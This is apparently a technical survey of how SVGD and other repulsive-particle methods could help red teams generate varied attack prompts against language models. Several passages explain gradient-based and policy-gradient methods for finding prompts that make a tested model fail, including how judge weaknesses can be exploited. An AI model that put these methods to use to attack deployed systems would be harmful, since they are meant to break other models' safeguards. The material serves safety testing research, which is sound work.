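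Warner and colleagues still list mode collapse as a weakness of adaptive stress testing, and describe the failures from diffusion-based sampling as more diverse and more likely to occur. Their evidence on likelihood is strong, but nine collisions are a small sample for judging diversity. The collapse also wasn't complete, since they found three clusters when they grouped the failures from adaptive stress testing by their pattern of errors.

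### What the successful cases have in common

| Work | One particle | Coordinates | Source of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A scene, or the settings of an action | A few dozen at most, if each object's pose takes six numbers | The network they retrain |
| Li and Chalvatzaki | A robot's movement | 2 to 128 | Formulas for cost and rules |
| Corso and colleagues (molecules) | The shape of a molecule | One per rotatable bond | A diffusion model |

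All of these inputs are continuous, unlike tokens. Moving a cup halfway between two positions gives another valid scene. Distance between scenes is also meaningful, because scenes with nearby coordinates look alike and usually behave alike.

The gradients are useful partly because the scores in these problems distinguish near misses from worse failures. A path that cuts two centimetres into an obstacle scores worse than a path that cuts in by one, so the gradient can guide a particle towards a valid path while it is still failing. Delecki and colleagues rely on the same kind of score, even though they use no gradients. A judge that gives every refusal 0 doesn't distinguish the refusals that were close to succeeding as attacks from the rest.

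The number of coordinates matters too. For 20 particles with 42 coordinates, the calculation in the previous section gives a standard deviation of about 27% of the correct value under the median rule. The particles still vary visibly at that spread, and they probably vary more in these problems because the targets are flatter.

Images are the most informative case because they meet only some of these conditions. They are continuous, and diffusion models supply excellent gradients for them, yet SVGD still produced blurry images with little variety. Stable Diffusion represents each image by 16,384 numbers. With that many, the same calculation gives four particles less than 1% of the correct standard deviation. The 20-token prompt in the previous section has five times as many coordinates.

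## What goes wrong when the particles are prompts?

SVGD needs a target density with a gradient, particles that can move in small steps, and a kernel whose gradient pushes similar particles apart. Text provides none of these. The reward-tilted density has values only at whole prompts, so it has no gradient. A prompt can't change by less than one token. You can measure how similar two prompts are, for instance by the share of positions where their tokens differ, but this measure has no gradient either. To run SVGD on prompts, you have to map them into a continuous space, move them there, and then turn them back into text.

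### Rounding to the nearest token

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and each prompt is a single token. A particle can be anywhere on the line, and at the end you round it to the nearest token. If two particles start close to 1 and the repulsion pushes them to 0.9 and 1.1, both still round to the token at 1, so the red team gets the same prompt twice. A particle has to move past 0.5 or 1.5 to change its prompt.

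Rounding after every step would be worse, because both particles would return to exactly 1 and, as duplicates, never separate again.

The attraction can also mislead. Suppose tokens 0, 1 and 2 have rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and that between the tokens the reward follows the curve

r(x) = 0.1 + 0.65x − 0.25x²

The slope at token 1 is 0.15, so the gradient points towards token 2. A straight line with that slope would reach a reward of 0.65 at token 2, but the actual reward there is 0.4, lower than at token 1. The curve peaks at 1.3, where there is no token. The slope at token 1 describes how the model responds to embeddings very close to that token. No text produces those embeddings, so the slope may be a poor guide to how the model responds to other tokens.

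With real embeddings, a particle can move a long way without changing its token. If 50,000 tokens had random embeddings of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, a particle that left one of them in a random direction would have to travel about ten times the distance between two tokens before it rounded to a different one. Real embeddings form clusters, so some tokens are easier to reach, and a gradient isn't a random direction. But the repulsion points away from other particles, not towards other tokens, and is very weak in so many dimensions, so it could easily change all 4,096 numbers without changing the token.

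### Tested models and judges without gradients

A continuous space doesn't help much if you can't compute a gradient in it. Computing one means backpropagating from the judge's score through the judge and the tested model, which requires the weights of both. Many red teams can only send text to the tested model and receive text back.

You can't easily estimate the gradient by trial and error either, because the interface accepts only whole tokens, not points between them. Even if it accepted arbitrary embeddings, changing one coordinate at a time would take 81,920 extra queries per particle at each step for a 20-token prompt with 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

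Two problems remain even with access to the model's weights. The model chooses its reply one token at a time, and gradients can't pass through these discrete choices. And if the judge gives 1 to a failure and 0 to everything else, its score is flat almost everywhere. Averaging over many replies makes the score more gradual, because a prompt that works 3% of the time then gets 0.03 instead of 0. But telling a 3% success rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence takes about 2,700 replies to each prompt.

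One possible remedy is to train a substitute that has a gradient. Yan and Zhou (2021), in *Stein variational gradient descent with local approximations*, do this for statistical problems where the target's gradient is unavailable or takes too much computation. They train a neural network to imitate the computationally demanding part of the calculation, use the network's gradient in SVGD, and refine the network during the run. A red team could similarly train a small model to predict the judge's score. However, if every prompt tried so far has scored 0, the small model will learn to predict 0 everywhere, and its gradient will be no more useful than the judge's.

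### Soft prompts

Another approach is to use soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that you feed to a language model in place of token embeddings. The vectors can take any values, so you can move them in small steps and calculate gradients as usual. People normally use soft prompts to adapt a model to a new task without changing its weights.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Soft Prompt Tuning*, ran SVGD with five soft prompts as particles on T5-base, a small language model from Google. Each soft prompt had 100 vectors of 768 numbers, or 76,800 coordinates. The target density favoured prompts that helped the model answer correctly across six language tasks. In each of 100,000 updates, they prepended every particle to one example from each task and calculated the gradient of the log-probability of the right answers. The backward pass through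 the model took 0.42 seconds and the SVGD calculation took 0.0035 seconds, so the interaction between particles added almost no computing time.

To stop the particles from bunching up, they used damped SVGD, which Ba and colleagues had proposed in their 2022 paper on variance collapse. It multiplies each particle's own gradient by a number λ below 1 and leaves everything else in the update alone. This addresses the cause described earlier, which is that nothing cancels a particle's own gradient. For a standard normal target, adding λ to the earlier calculation gives a variance of

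v = n/(d(eλ − 1))

With λ = 1 this is the undamped result. The variance is exactly 1, the correct value, when λ = (1 + n/d)/e, which is 0.3679 for five particles and 76,800 coordinates. But λ has to be almost exactly right. At 0.37 the variance falls to about 0.01, and at 0.367 the attraction is too weak to stop the particles from drifting apart forever.

Lee and colleagues report a λ of about 0.368, although the formula they print for it would give 1, which means no damping. The calculation above also assumes a kernel value of 1/e between particles, but their form of the median rule gives about 1/6 for five particles. The same balance of forces then leaves a variance of only about 0.0001, roughly four times what it would be without damping. They acknowledge that their particles may all have ended up near the peak.

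The bunching hardly mattered for Lee and colleagues' purpose, because they averaged the five particles into one soft prompt and used it as the starting point for new tasks. This prompt scored an average of 88.7 on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, compared with 87.1 for a single soft prompt trained on all six original tasks together. On five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder set, it scored 74.6, compared with 72.3. Using ten particles instead of five gave slightly lower scores, 88.4 on GLUE and 74.1 on SuperGLUE. Lee and colleagues suggest that bunching might even help, since the average of several nearby solutions is often a good solution. A red team needs varied prompts, and the average of a long sum and a French sum is probably not an attack of either kind. So the experiment shows that SVGD can run on soft prompts, but not that it keeps them varied.

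The larger problem is that nobody can type a soft prompt, because text can only produce the embeddings in the vocabulary, while the vectors of a soft prompt can lie anywhere between or beyond them. Rounding each vector to its nearest token causes the earlier rounding problem at 100 positions at once, and the resulting text may have no effect. A soft prompt that makes a model fail reveals something about the model, but there may be no text that causes the same failure.

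Soft prompts also have no natural reference probability, because p_ref assigns probabilities to tokens, not to arbitrary vectors. Lee and colleagues treated all soft prompts as equally likely in advance. Doing the same in red-teaming would remove the part of the reward-tilted density that keeps prompts close to ordinary language.

### Probabilities instead of tokens

You can also keep the tokens but make the choice between them gradual. For each position in the prompt, you store a probability for every token in the vocabulary and then adjust the probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax is a way to sample from these probabilities that still has a gradient:

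1. For each token, draw a random number g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The numbers g follow what is called a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add g to the logarithm of the token's probability. If you simply took the token with the largest sum, you would pick each token exactly as often as its probability requires. But that choice jumps from one token to another, so it has no useful gradient.
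3. Instead, divide each sum by a temperature T (unrelated to β), take the exponential, and scale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives each token a weight.
4. Feed the model the weighted average of the token embeddings.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose the tokens at 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the random draws are 0.3, −0.2 and 1.0. The sums are −1.31, −0.89 and −0.20, so the draw favours token 2. The model's input depends on T:

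| T | Weights of tokens 0, 1 and 2 | Input to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.08, 0.19, 0.73 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 |

At T = 1 the input is closest to token 1, even though the draw picked token 2. Lowering T fixes this, but the weights then hardly respond to small changes in the probabilities. The gradient is close to zero for most draws and very large for a few.

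Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, applied the Gumbel-softmax to attack prompts. They tested a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA and used a model of the same size as the judge. The prompt had six tokens, and every token in the vocabulary started out equally likely at each position. They also applied the Gumbel-softmax to each token of the reply, which was four tokens long in training. The judge therefore scored a blend of possible replies, and the gradient could pass from its score back through the reply to the prompt's probabilities. At the end, they took the most likely token at each position. They repeated this with different random seeds to get 200 prompts.

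One variant added a penalty for unnatural prompts, another hid the prompt from the judge, and a third trained a language model to write the prompts. The baselines were an attacker trained with reinforcement learning and a set of prompts written by people. A larger, separate classifier decided which attacks had worked.

| Source of the prompts | Unique prompts that worked | Overlap between prompts (self-BLEU) | Coherence, from 1 to 5 |
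|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient method | 33% | 0.24 | 1.73 |
| With a penalty for unnatural prompts | 86% | 0.08 | 2.29 |
| With the prompt hidden from the judge | 42% | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| With a trained prompt writer | 20% | 0.24 | 2.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11% | 0.35 | 5.00 |
| People | 3% | 0.01 | not rated |

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. Two of the researchers rated the coherence themselves.

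The reinforcement-learning attacker had clearly collapsed. It found 22 working prompts in 200 attempts and only 24 in 400, because most of the additional prompts were repeats. All four gradient methods found more working prompts, with less overlap. But low overlap doesn't show that a method found several attack modes, since strings of random words would also overlap very little. The gradient method with the lowest overlap also produced the least coherent prompts.

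Some of the success came from mistakes by the judge. According to the judge used in training, 71% of the basic method's prompts were unique and successful, but according to the separate classifier only 33% were. Several methods produced a lot of German, probably because the judge was trained mostly on English and made more mistakes in German. Wichers and colleagues got better results for the version with the penalty after removing German tokens from the vocabulary, and those are the results in the table.

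The basic method did hold up better than reinforcement learning against a version of the model trained to give safer replies. On that version, 18% of the method's prompts were unique and worked, compared with 1% for the reinforcement-learning attacker. The variant that hid the prompt from the judge found no such prompts. On the original model, that variant's success rate doubled from 42% to 84% when the prompt grew to nine tokens and the training reply to six.

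None of these methods included repulsion. Except in the variant with a trained prompt writer, the variety came from separate runs, much like hill-climbing from independent starting points. The training settings also affected which attacks turned up. One kind of expression appeared in about half of the prompts under one group of settings and in none under another.

SVGD might not improve on separate runs here. You could make each set of probabilities a particle, but repulsion could then push particles apart without changing the prompts they round to. For example, a position with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and one with 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 both round to the same token, and differ only in how strongly they favour it. The number of coordinates would also rise, to a million for 20 positions and 50,000 tokens. Applying the kernel to the averaged embeddings would reduce that, but only to 81,920.

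As Wichers and colleagues note, the method works only if you have the tested model's weights and a differentiable judge. It can't attack a model available only through an API or use a rule-based judge. Replies today are also much longer than four tokens, and the gradient would have to pass back through every token.

### Weights instead of gradients

A different approach is to change SVGD so that it needs only the values of the target density, not its gradient. Han and Liu (2018), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent Without Gradient*, use a surrogate density ρ, which can be any positive smooth density whose gradient you can calculate. Their update is

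φ(x_i) = (1/W) Σ_j w(x_j) [k(x_j, x_i) ∇log ρ(x_j) + ∇_{x_j} k(x_j, x_i)]

where w(x) = ρ(x)/p(x) is called an importance weight and W is the sum of the weights of all the particles. This is the ordinary update for ρ, except that each particle's influence depends on its weight. The normalising constants of p and ρ cancel when you divide by W.

The weights correct for using the wrong gradient. The update stops moving the particles when, after weighting, they look like a sample from ρ. If the particles have density q, their weighted density is proportional to q · ρ/p, and this matches ρ exactly when q equals p. Han and Liu also prove that, for a differentiable target, their update is ordinary SVGD with the kernel w(x) w(y) k(x, y), so the usual theory applies.

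The simplest choice is a constant ρ. Its gradient is zero, so only repulsion remains, and each particle pushes the others with a strength proportional to 1/p. Particles in low-density regions push hardest, so the set gathers where the density is high. In a two-dimensional test, this version estimated the mean fairly well but spread the particles too widely, the opposite of SVGD's usual fault. A ρ centred on the target with about three times its variance gave the best results.

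In a harder test, the target was a mixture of ten bell curves in 25 dimensions, typically about four widths apart, and ρ was a single wide bell curve. The gradient-free method did much worse than ordinary SVGD. Han and Liu then added annealing, which moved the target gradually from a simple starting density to the mixture. At each step, they built a new ρ from the target's values at the current particles. The method then did only slightly worse than ordinary SVGD. They measured how well the particles matched the target overall and in mean and variance, but not how many of the ten curves the particles found.

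### From tokens to regions on a line

The gradient-free method still needs a continuous space. Han, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Stein Variational Inference for Discrete Distributions*, supply one by giving each discrete value its own region. In one of their examples, three values have probabilities 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. We can treat these values as tokens 0, 1 and 2 and convert them as follows:

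1. Start with a standard normal density, p₀.
2. Cut the line into three regions that each contain a third of the normal distribution's probability. The cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43.
3. Assign one token to each region. Γ(x) is the token whose region contains x.
4. In each region, multiply the normal density by the probability of that region's token.

This gives the density

p_c(x) ∝ p₀(x) · p*(Γ(x))

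where p* is the original distribution over tokens. If you sample a point from p_c and look up its region, you get each token with the right probability. For a prompt with several positions, you do the same along one coordinate per position.

The new density is smooth inside each region and jumps at the borders. At −0.43 it rises by a factor of 1.8, and at 0.43 it falls by a third. Inside a region, p* is constant, so the log-density gradient is −x, whatever the tokens' probabilities are. Ordinary SVGD would therefore move the particles toward the normal distribution, which gives each token a third of them.

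In the gradient-free update, this information comes from the weights. With ρ = p₀, a particle's weight is 1/p*, which is 4 for token 0, about 2.2 for token 1 and about 3.3 for token 2. The update stops moving the particles when each region has a third of the total weight. That happens when 25%, 45% and 30% of the particles are in the three regions, because 0.25 × 4, 0.45 × 2.2 and 0.30 × 3.3 are all about 1.

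This approach appeals to red teams because the weights require only the judge's score and the prompt's probability under a reference model. A red team can therefore test a model it can reach only through an interface. The final particles also always correspond to real tokens.

Han and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem:

- The Ising model is a grid in which each cell is +1 or −1 and depends on its neighbours. On a 10 × 10 grid, their particles estimated the cells' averages better than Gibbs sampling, a standard method that redraws one cell at a time. They also did better than the same number of exact random samples.
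- On a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with 100 binary variables in this test, their samples were closer to reference samples than those from Gibbs sampling or another established method, after 500 steps of each.
- They trained groups of image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their groups classified images more accurately than groups of the same size from two other methods.

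Han and colleagues credit the last result to the way the networks interacted during training. That is encouraging, but accuracy doesn't measure how different the networks were. *STAMP* (2023) later used the same idea to choose a robot's discrete actions and continuous movements together, and found several different plans in parallel.

### Long prompts and large vocabularies

In the benchmarks, every variable had only two possible values. With 50,000 tokens, each region near the centre of the normal distribution is only about 0.00005 wide, so a step of 0.1 would carry a particle past roughly 2,000 tokens. Much smaller steps are possible, but the particle would need a very large number of them to move far.

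The order of the tokens is also a problem. The method puts the whole vocabulary on a line, so each token has only two neighbours, and most of the many tokens related to it would have to be far away. The probability would therefore jump almost at random from one region to the next, and a kernel that treats neighbouring regions as similar would be comparing unrelated words.

Writing each token as a binary number could avoid the narrow regions. Sixteen binary digits are enough for 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt would need 320 binary variables, only about three times as many as the restricted Boltzmann machine had. The number of coordinates therefore isn't necessarily the main obstacle. But changing one digit would usually replace a token with an unrelated one, so the density would still be extremely uneven.

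This unevenness matters because the weights magnify it. Suppose ten particles represent 20-token prompts, and the least natural prompt is on average a tenth as likely per token as the others. If the rewards are equal, its weight is 10²⁰ times as large as each of the others', so it determines almost the whole update. The other nine particles then have almost no influence on each other, so two good attacks in the same region barely repel each other.

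The reward has a similar effect. At β = 0.1, a prompt with reward 0 has about 8,000 times the weight of an equally natural prompt with reward 0.9. The weights also amplify noise in the judge's score. A score that is 0.1 too low multiplies the weight by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by 22,000 at β = 0.01.

The weights would be nearly equal if the surrogate were close to the target. Han and colleagues use a closer surrogate for the restricted Boltzmann machine, replacing the jump between −1 and +1 with a smooth curve. This works because the machine's formula is also defined for values between −1 and +1. For prompts, you would need a smooth function that predicts which texts are natural and which make the tested model fail. A red team that had such a function would already have solved much of its problem.

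Fisher and Oates (2022) found similar limits in *Gradient-Free Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, which uses the same weights to measure how well a set of points matches a target. Their measure can fail when there are too many dimensions or when the regions of high probability are far apart. Attack prompts probably have both problems. Fisher and Oates also prove that the measure can shrink to zero even though the points don't approach the target. They rule this out when the surrogate never becomes vanishingly small compared with the target and some further conditions hold, including that the target has no jumps.

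### Kinks and jumps

Dang, Burns and Liang (2026), in *Anchored Stein Variational Gradient Descent Algorithm for Non-smooth Sampling*, extend the theory to some densities that aren't smooth. Their update is almost the same as Han and Liu's, with a smooth reference density in the role of ρ, and their main advance is in the proofs. Han and Liu assumed that the target density has a gradient everywhere. Dang and colleagues require only that its logarithm is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness can't exceed some maximum within any bounded region. Under some further conditions, they show which direction lowers the KL divergence fastest and bound the average error over a run.

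Under this condition, the logarithm of a density can have kinks but not jumps, because a jump is infinitely steep. For example, −|x| is allowed because its slope is never steeper than 1, even though it has a corner at 0. The density that Han and colleagues build from discrete values jumps at nearly every border between regions, so the new results don't cover it.

The theory applies if you replace each jump with a steep ramp, but the error bound would probably be too loose to be useful. The bound, from Dang and colleagues, gets worse as the weights change more steeply, and a ramp would have to fit inside a region 0.00005 wide.

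The gradient-free method may still work on densities with jumps, as it did in the benchmarks. The argument about weighted particles uses only the values of the target, so the correct distribution remains a fixed point despite the jumps, but a proof that the particles converge to it is missing.

The rounding problem disappears if each particle represents a distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt. In *Stein Variational Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), each particle is the set of parameters of a distribution that generates discrete solutions. These parameters can change slightly and still generate only valid solutions, and policy gradients can estimate which way to move them without differentiating through text.

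## Can the particles be prompt generators instead of prompts?

SVGD could treat each attacker as a particle, with the attacker's weights θ as its coordinates. A small change to θ slightly changes π_θ(x), the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, but everything it writes is still text. With ten attackers, ideally one would end up writing long sums while another wrote French numbers.

### Estimating a gradient from sampled rewards

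The score of a particle is now the attacker's average reward:

J(θ) = Σ_x π_θ(x) r(x)

Since θ affects only the probabilities, the gradient of J doesn't involve the gradient of r:

∇J(θ) = Σ_x r(x) ∇π_θ(x)

Nobody can add up this sum over all possible prompts. But ∇π_θ(x) equals π_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x), by the chain rule, which gives

∇J(θ) = E[r(x) ∇log π_θ(x)]

where the average is over prompts that the attacker writes. You can estimate it by sampling some prompts. The tested model and the judge only have to return a score, and ∇log π_θ(x) comes from the attacker, whose weights the red team has. This is the simplest policy gradient, known as REINFORCE.

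The probabilities always add up to 1, so E[∇log π_θ(x)] is zero, and subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate. Setting b to the average reward usually makes the estimate less noisy.

For example, an attacker with a single weight θ might write a French sum with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and an ordinary prompt otherwise. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for a French sum and −p for an ordinary prompt. In this example, p is 0.2, and the reward is 0.9 for French sums and 0 for ordinary prompts. If two out of ten sampled prompts are French sums, the gradient estimate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8/10 = 0.144, which happens to equal the true gradient. Subtracting the average reward of 0.18 from each reward reduces the standard deviation of one prompt's contribution from 0.29 to 0.22.

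If none of the ten prompts is a French sum, all the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing about French sums. This happens 11% of the time at p = 0.2 and 90% of the time at p = 0.01. So sampling replaces the missing gradient, but it works badly when successes are rare.

### Stein Variational Policy Gradient

The idea of running SVGD on whole policies comes from Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*. They look for a distribution q over weights that maximises

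E_q[J(θ)] − α · KL(q‖q₀)

where q₀ says which weights are plausible in advance and α is a temperature. By the same identity as for prompts, the best q is

q(θ) ∝ q₀(θ) · exp(J(θ)/α)

This is a density over attackers, not prompts, though it looks like the reward-tilted density. In the arithmetic example, an attacker that writes only long sums has an average reward of 0.95, and one that writes only French sums has 0.90. The density is 1.6 times as high for the long-sum attacker as for the French-sum attacker at α = 0.1, and 148 times as high at α = 0.01. The number of particles each kind of attacker should get also depends on how many weight settings produce it, which nobody knows.

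Putting this target into SVGD gives the update

φ(θ_i) = (1/n) Σ_j [k(θ_j, θ_i) (g_j/α + ∇log q₀(θ_j)) + ∇_{θ_j} k(θ_j, θ_i)]

where g_j is the sampled estimate of ∇J(θ_j). Each attacker learns from its own rewards and from those of similar attackers, while the last term pushes their weights apart.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They trained 16 agents with a flat q₀, the median rule and 10,000 samples per agent in each iteration. They compared these with 16 agents that didn't interact and with one agent that got all 160,000 samples. The table gives the best agent's return (higher is better) on the two harder tasks, with REINFORCE and with actor-critic, a less noisy policy gradient.

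| Task and gradient | One agent | 16 independent agents | 16 SVGD agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up, REINFORCE | 233 | 391 | 427 |
| Pole swing-up, actor-critic | 309 | 420 | 437 |
| Double pendulum, REINFORCE | −892 | −797 | −320 |
| Double pendulum, actor-critic | −939 | −257 | −245 |

With actor-critic, the SVGD agents' main advantage over independent ones was that they learned faster. On the swing-up task, they came within 5% of their best return after 171 episodes, while the independent agents took 474. SVGD also produced many good agents, whereas only the top few independent agents did well. For a red team that wants many working attackers, this may be more useful than a slightly better top attacker.

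The evidence that the agents behaved differently is weaker. Liu and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the states that the best four agents visited. The SVGD agents' maps looked different, while three of the independent agents' maps looked alike. But those three agents performed poorly, and projecting to two dimensions can create or hide differences.

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* counts behaviours directly. In one of its tasks, a small drone can reach its goal by either of two routes. In all six training runs, a population of 64 policies kept both routes, with an average split of 34 to 30. A red team would want this result, but the experiment doesn't include 64 policies trained without interaction. If each policy had picked a route at random, the population would almost certainly have kept both as well. On the paper's hardest timing task, success rises from 0%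 with one policy to 88% with 64. However, the larger population got 64 times as much simulated experience, and the researchers could then choose its best member. The method also took its gradients from a differentiable simulator, which a red team doesn't have.

### Seven agents on discrete problems

*Stein Variational Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* takes the method to discrete problems where only the score of a complete solution is available. Its algorithm, SVGD-EDA, extends the estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which samples solutions from a distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. Each agent stores one number for every binary variable, the log-odds that the variable is 1, and draws the variables independently. For variables with three values, it stores three numbers. One round goes as follows:

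1. Each of seven agents samples 13 solutions, which makes 91 in total.
2. The algorithm ranks all 91 from 0 (best) to 90 (worst) and gives each one the score S = 1 − 2 · rank/90, so the best gets 1 and the worst gets −1.
3. For each agent, it averages S(x) ∇log π_θ(x) over the agent's 13 solutions. For a binary variable that the agent sets to 1 with probability p, the gradient is 1 − p if the variable came out as 1 and −p if it came out as 0.
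4. It moves all the agents with the update above, using these averages as g_j, a flat q₀ and a temperature of 0.015.

Because the algorithm uses ranks, the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and the same settings work on different problems. But ranks have two drawbacks for red-teaming. If an agent wrote both long sums with a reward of 0.95 and French sums with a reward of 0.90, the French sums would always rank lower, and the agent would learn to avoid them almost as if they had failed. The algorithm also breaks ties at random, so if 90 of the 91 prompts get a reward of 0, it ranks those 90 in random order.

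The test problems were NK landscapes, artificial problems in which each variable's contribution to the score depends on its own value and on those of K other variables. A higher K creates more local peaks. The tests covered 24 settings, with 64, 128 or 256 variables, two or three values per variable, and K from 1 to 8. Each setting had 100 runs, each limited to 50,000 evaluations, or about 550 rounds.

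SVGD-EDA ranked first in 17 of the 24 settings, against more than 80 other algorithms, and second in four. Its other three results were much worse, and all came from three-valued problems with K = 8:

| Variables | Rank of SVGD-EDA | Its average score | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14 of 83 | 0.763 | 0.778 |
| 128 | 44 of 83 | 0.749 | 0.762 |
| 256 | 46 of 83 | 0.729 | 0.755 |

These are the settings most like text, where a token has tens of thousands of possible values and its effect depends on many other tokens. Part of the problem may be that each agent draws its variables independently. An agent that combines two good solutions then produces a jumble of both, like a prompt whose words are each picked from one of two different attacks. A language model would avoid this because it chooses each token based on the earlier ones. But the independent draws can't be the whole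 explanation, since SVGD-EDA came first on all three binary problems with K = 8.

The paper also compares the seven agents with seven that don't interact. Interaction made little difference on small binary problems with K up to 4, but it improved the score by more than 10% on the three-valued problems and by up to 15% on the largest and most rugged binary problems. The paper's explanation is that repulsion keeps the agents varied enough to escape local peaks.

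The comparison can't establish that, because it removes the sharing of gradients along with the repulsion. The repulsion looks too weak to explain much. Suppose two agents typically differ by 1 in each of 256 log-odds. Under the median rule, one agent pushes on each of the other's log-odds with a strength of 2 log 7/(7 × 256), or about 0.002. The temperature reduces this to about 0.00003 relative to the reward term, whose random error is about 0.08 for a variable that an agent hasn't yet settled. Over 550 rounds, the pushes would add up to about 0.02 and the random errors to about 2. The repulsion is stronger when agents are much closer together, so it may matter early on.

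The agents without interaction are also a weak baseline. On the largest binary problems with K = 8, a 15% gap would put their score at about 0.64, while PBIL, an older algorithm with a single distribution, scored 0.732, almost the same as SVGD-EDA's 0.733. One reason may be that the agents without interaction still divide their gradients by seven, so at the same step size each learns seven times more slowly than it would without the division. Slow learning doesn't explain the whole difference, though. On one of the three-valued problems, both versions levelled off after about 20,000 evaluations, and only the interacting agents later found a solution about 10% better.

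We can't tell from these results how many modes the agents found, because the paper measures only the best score. Seven agents that all moved to the same excellent solution would score just as well as seven that found different ones.

### Experts inside one language model

Dia (2026), in *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization*, applies a similar update to a language model. The method, VP₂O, treats each expert in a mixture-of-experts model as a particle. Experts are blocks of weights within a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Dia's model has 20 experts per layer and 33 billion weights, about 4 billion of them active at a time.

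The kernel compares the experts' outputs. For each expert, Dia finds the direction p_i in which the expert's output matrix W_i has its strongest effect.

 The kernel K_ij is a multiple of the cosine of the angle between p_i and p_j. Expert i then moves in the direction

Σ_j a_ij K_ij g_j + λ Σ_j b_ij ∇_{W_i} K_ij

The masks a_ij and b_ij determine which experts interact. Experts that the router often activates together share gradients, and a_ij is zero for all other pairs. Repulsion is meant to act only between experts that the router rarely activates together, and b_ij is zero for all other pairs. The repulsion strength λ is 0.1.

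The second term has the wrong sign as printed. SVGD differentiates the kernel with respect to the other particle, which pushes particle i away from it, and Dia gives that form correctly when introducing SVGD. But its formula for the experts differentiates with respect to expert i's own weights and adds the result, so each step makes the two experts more similar. For example, if two experts' directions are at 0° and 60°, their cosine is 0.50. The printed term turns the first towards the second, and once the first reaches 10°, the cosine is 0.64. A minus sign would fix this, and the code used for the experiments may well have one.

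Dia trained the model with VP₂O and with ordinary GRPO, and averaged the results over all saved versions:

| Benchmark | Longest output | GRPO | VP₂O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 8K tokens | 1419 | 1416 |
| Codeforces rating | 16K tokens | 1487 | 1666 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 8K tokens | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16K tokens | 75.9% | 77.5% |

Training took only 5–8% longer. Dia attributes the 179-point gain on Codeforces to repulsion, arguing that longer outputs give it more room to produce different solution strategies. But VP₂O also adds a separate penalty for experts with overlapping outputs and replaces GRPO's limits on the size of each update, and either change could have caused the gain. Dia didn't measure how much the experts overlapped, how evenly the router used them, or how varied the model's answers were.

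Even if the experts became more varied, they wouldn't be separate attackers. An expert is one block in one layer, and the model needs experts from every layer to write a single token. Twenty very different experts could still combine into a model that frames every request as fiction.

### Repulsion between whole language models

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. Its method, RePPO, adds a kernel-based repulsion to each policy's ordinary policy gradient, with a bonus for moving the policy's measured behavioural features away from those of its neighbours. RePPO isn't SVGD, because the policies don't share gradients.

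They trained five versions of a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The features described how a solution was written, such as how much Python code it contained. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which runs from 1, when all five versions behave alike, to 5, when each behaves very differently from the others.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Vendi score |
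|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Independent | 42.3% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | With repulsion | 41.3% | 1.85 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Independent | 56.0% | 1.03 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | With repulsion | 55.0% | 2.57 |

The independent versions ended up almost identical on these features, even though each had its own random seed. This is a bad sign for red teams that rely on separate training runs for variety. Repulsion separated the versions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Hedayatian and colleagues note that the differences were mostly in presentation, not strategy, and the repelled population solved no more problems than the independent one. The equivalent in red-teaming might be five attackers that use the same trick in different writing styles.

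Repulsion did lead to a new strategy in another experiment, on the video game Seaquest. Every independently trained policy kept its submarine near the sea floor. With repulsion, the best policy in four of five runs stayed just below the surface and outscored all the independent ones. The submarine's depth was one of the measured features, so repulsion was already pushing in a useful direction. A red team would have to know which features distinguish its attack modes.

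### When diversity harms training

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, moderate repulsion worked best, at a temperature of 10. At 100, the agents pushed each other away so strongly that they never settled on good policies. At very low temperatures, the agents' weights drifted so far apart that they stopped influencing each other. Returns on the swing-up task were above 400, so a temperature of 10 is equivalent to about 0.02 for rewards between 0 and 1.

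Hedayatian and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained 32 policies to make a simulated humanoid run. Raising the limit on repulsion from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi score from 3.9 to 6.3, with little change in the average return. Raising it to 8 added only 0.4 to the Vendi score, while the average return fell from 6,200 to 4,691. They also tried the exact gradient of their objective, which penalises good policies for overlapping. When many good policies overlapped, as often happened early on, this gradient rewarded them for getting worse, and the policies never recovered. SVGD with an always-positive kernel, such as the Gaussian, can't reverse the reward in this way.

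Diversity can also spoil the data that policies share. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, study a group of robot policies in which one leader learns from its own samples and those of five followers. The leader has to weight each follower's action by

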